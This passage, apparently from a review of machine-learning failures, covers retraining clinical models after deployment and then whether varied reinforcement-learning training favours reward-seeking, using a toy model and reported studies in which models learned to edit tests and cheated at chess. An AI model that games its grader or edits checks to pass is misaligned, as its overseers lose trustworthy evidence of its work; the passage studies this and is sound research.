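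### Retraining after deployment

The remedies so far act before release or rely on an expert when a decision is made. Hospitals can also update a model with their own records. In the sepsis studies, the closest test of this compared Epic's original and revised models. But Epic changed the label as well as allowing local training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It also measured how well the models ranked patients, not whether more of them survived.

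Retraining can even make a fault harder to find if the model has influenced the new records. In the hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO from transplant patients, suppose that 30% of them would survive with the treatment. The model predicts 8%, so the hospital does not offer it and 5% survive. A model retrained on those records would predict 5%, which fits the recent data better than 8% but is further from the true survival rate with ECMO. To learn that rate, the hospital would have to treat some patients despite the model's low predictions, ideally in a randomised trial.

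### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

The maze experiments and the CoinRun results strongly support varied training, but it may also have a drawback. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

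The argument builds on a simple idea, which *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out. Training strengthens a pattern of reasoning to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that training reinforces. *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. If a model reasons about its grader in a share p of its attempts at a task, its average reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

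Here s is the model's average reward when it reasons about the grader, and l is its average reward when it relies on *local skill*, the habits it has learned for that task. If s is greater than l, training increases p. But l also rises with practice, so the outcome depends on which grows faster.

A simplified version of this model shows the effect of variety. Suppose that a language model seeks reward by reasoning about its grader in 1 attempt in 1,000, and that this succeeds 60% of the time on any task. Local skill succeeds 30% of the time on a new task and gains 10 percentage points with each round of practice on it, up to 90%. Each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by its success rate divided by that of local skill. On a new task this ratio is 60/30, so the odds double. The developer can run 20 rounds in total.

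| Number of tasks | Rounds on each | Reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Less than 0.001% |
| 4 | 5 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.9% |

With one task, reward-seeking becomes more common for three rounds, until local skill catches up, and then almost disappears. With 20 tasks, local skill never exceeds 30% on any of them, while every round strengthens the habit of reasoning about the grader.

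The result depends on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers from task to task and local skill does not. If local skill transferred completely, 20 tasks would give the same result as one. *Physics of RL* finds that variety favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking has an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as local skill. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win. According to the post, the details should not be taken seriously, since it treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not and assumes that the two kinds of skill develop separately. In practice, a model that has worked out what its grader rewards still needs the skill to produce it.

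The prediction is consistent with the maze experiments, which varied the levels within a single task, so the skill of getting through mazes carried over from one level to the next. The added levels also exposed a proxy goal, because a mouse that heads for the corner gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere. An agent that successfully seeks reward itself would lose none on those levels. Varied situations can therefore remove many wrong goals and still leave reward-seeking, and spreading a fixed budget over many unrelated tasks may make reward-seeking more likely.

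The two findings could conflict if a developer used regret to choose tasks for a language model whose grader is faulty. In a coding task, for example, a program that edits the tests might get a full score of 1, while an honest attempt gets 0.6. The honest model would then have a regret of 0.4 by the grader's scores. A method that looks for high regret would present that task repeatedly until the model learned to edit the tests. This could not happen in the mazes, because the reward was always right.

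There is little evidence yet on how strongly variety favours reward-seeking in real models. Højmark and colleagues measured how reward-seeking rose across stages of a single o3 run, but did not compare runs with more and less variety. The blogger vigji tried to repeat their experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

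*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* comes closer to testing variety. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a large set of hackable coding tasks, some of which they built to make the hacks as diverse as possible. They wanted the models to learn reward hacking in general instead of memorising a few tricks. Both models learned to hack, and they also cheated in a chess test outside their training. But the habit spread only partially, because the models sometimes passed over shortcuts the researchers found obvious, or made little effort to find them. A model that consistently sought reward would not do this. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, using the same amount of computing, then measure how closely each copy follows its grader.
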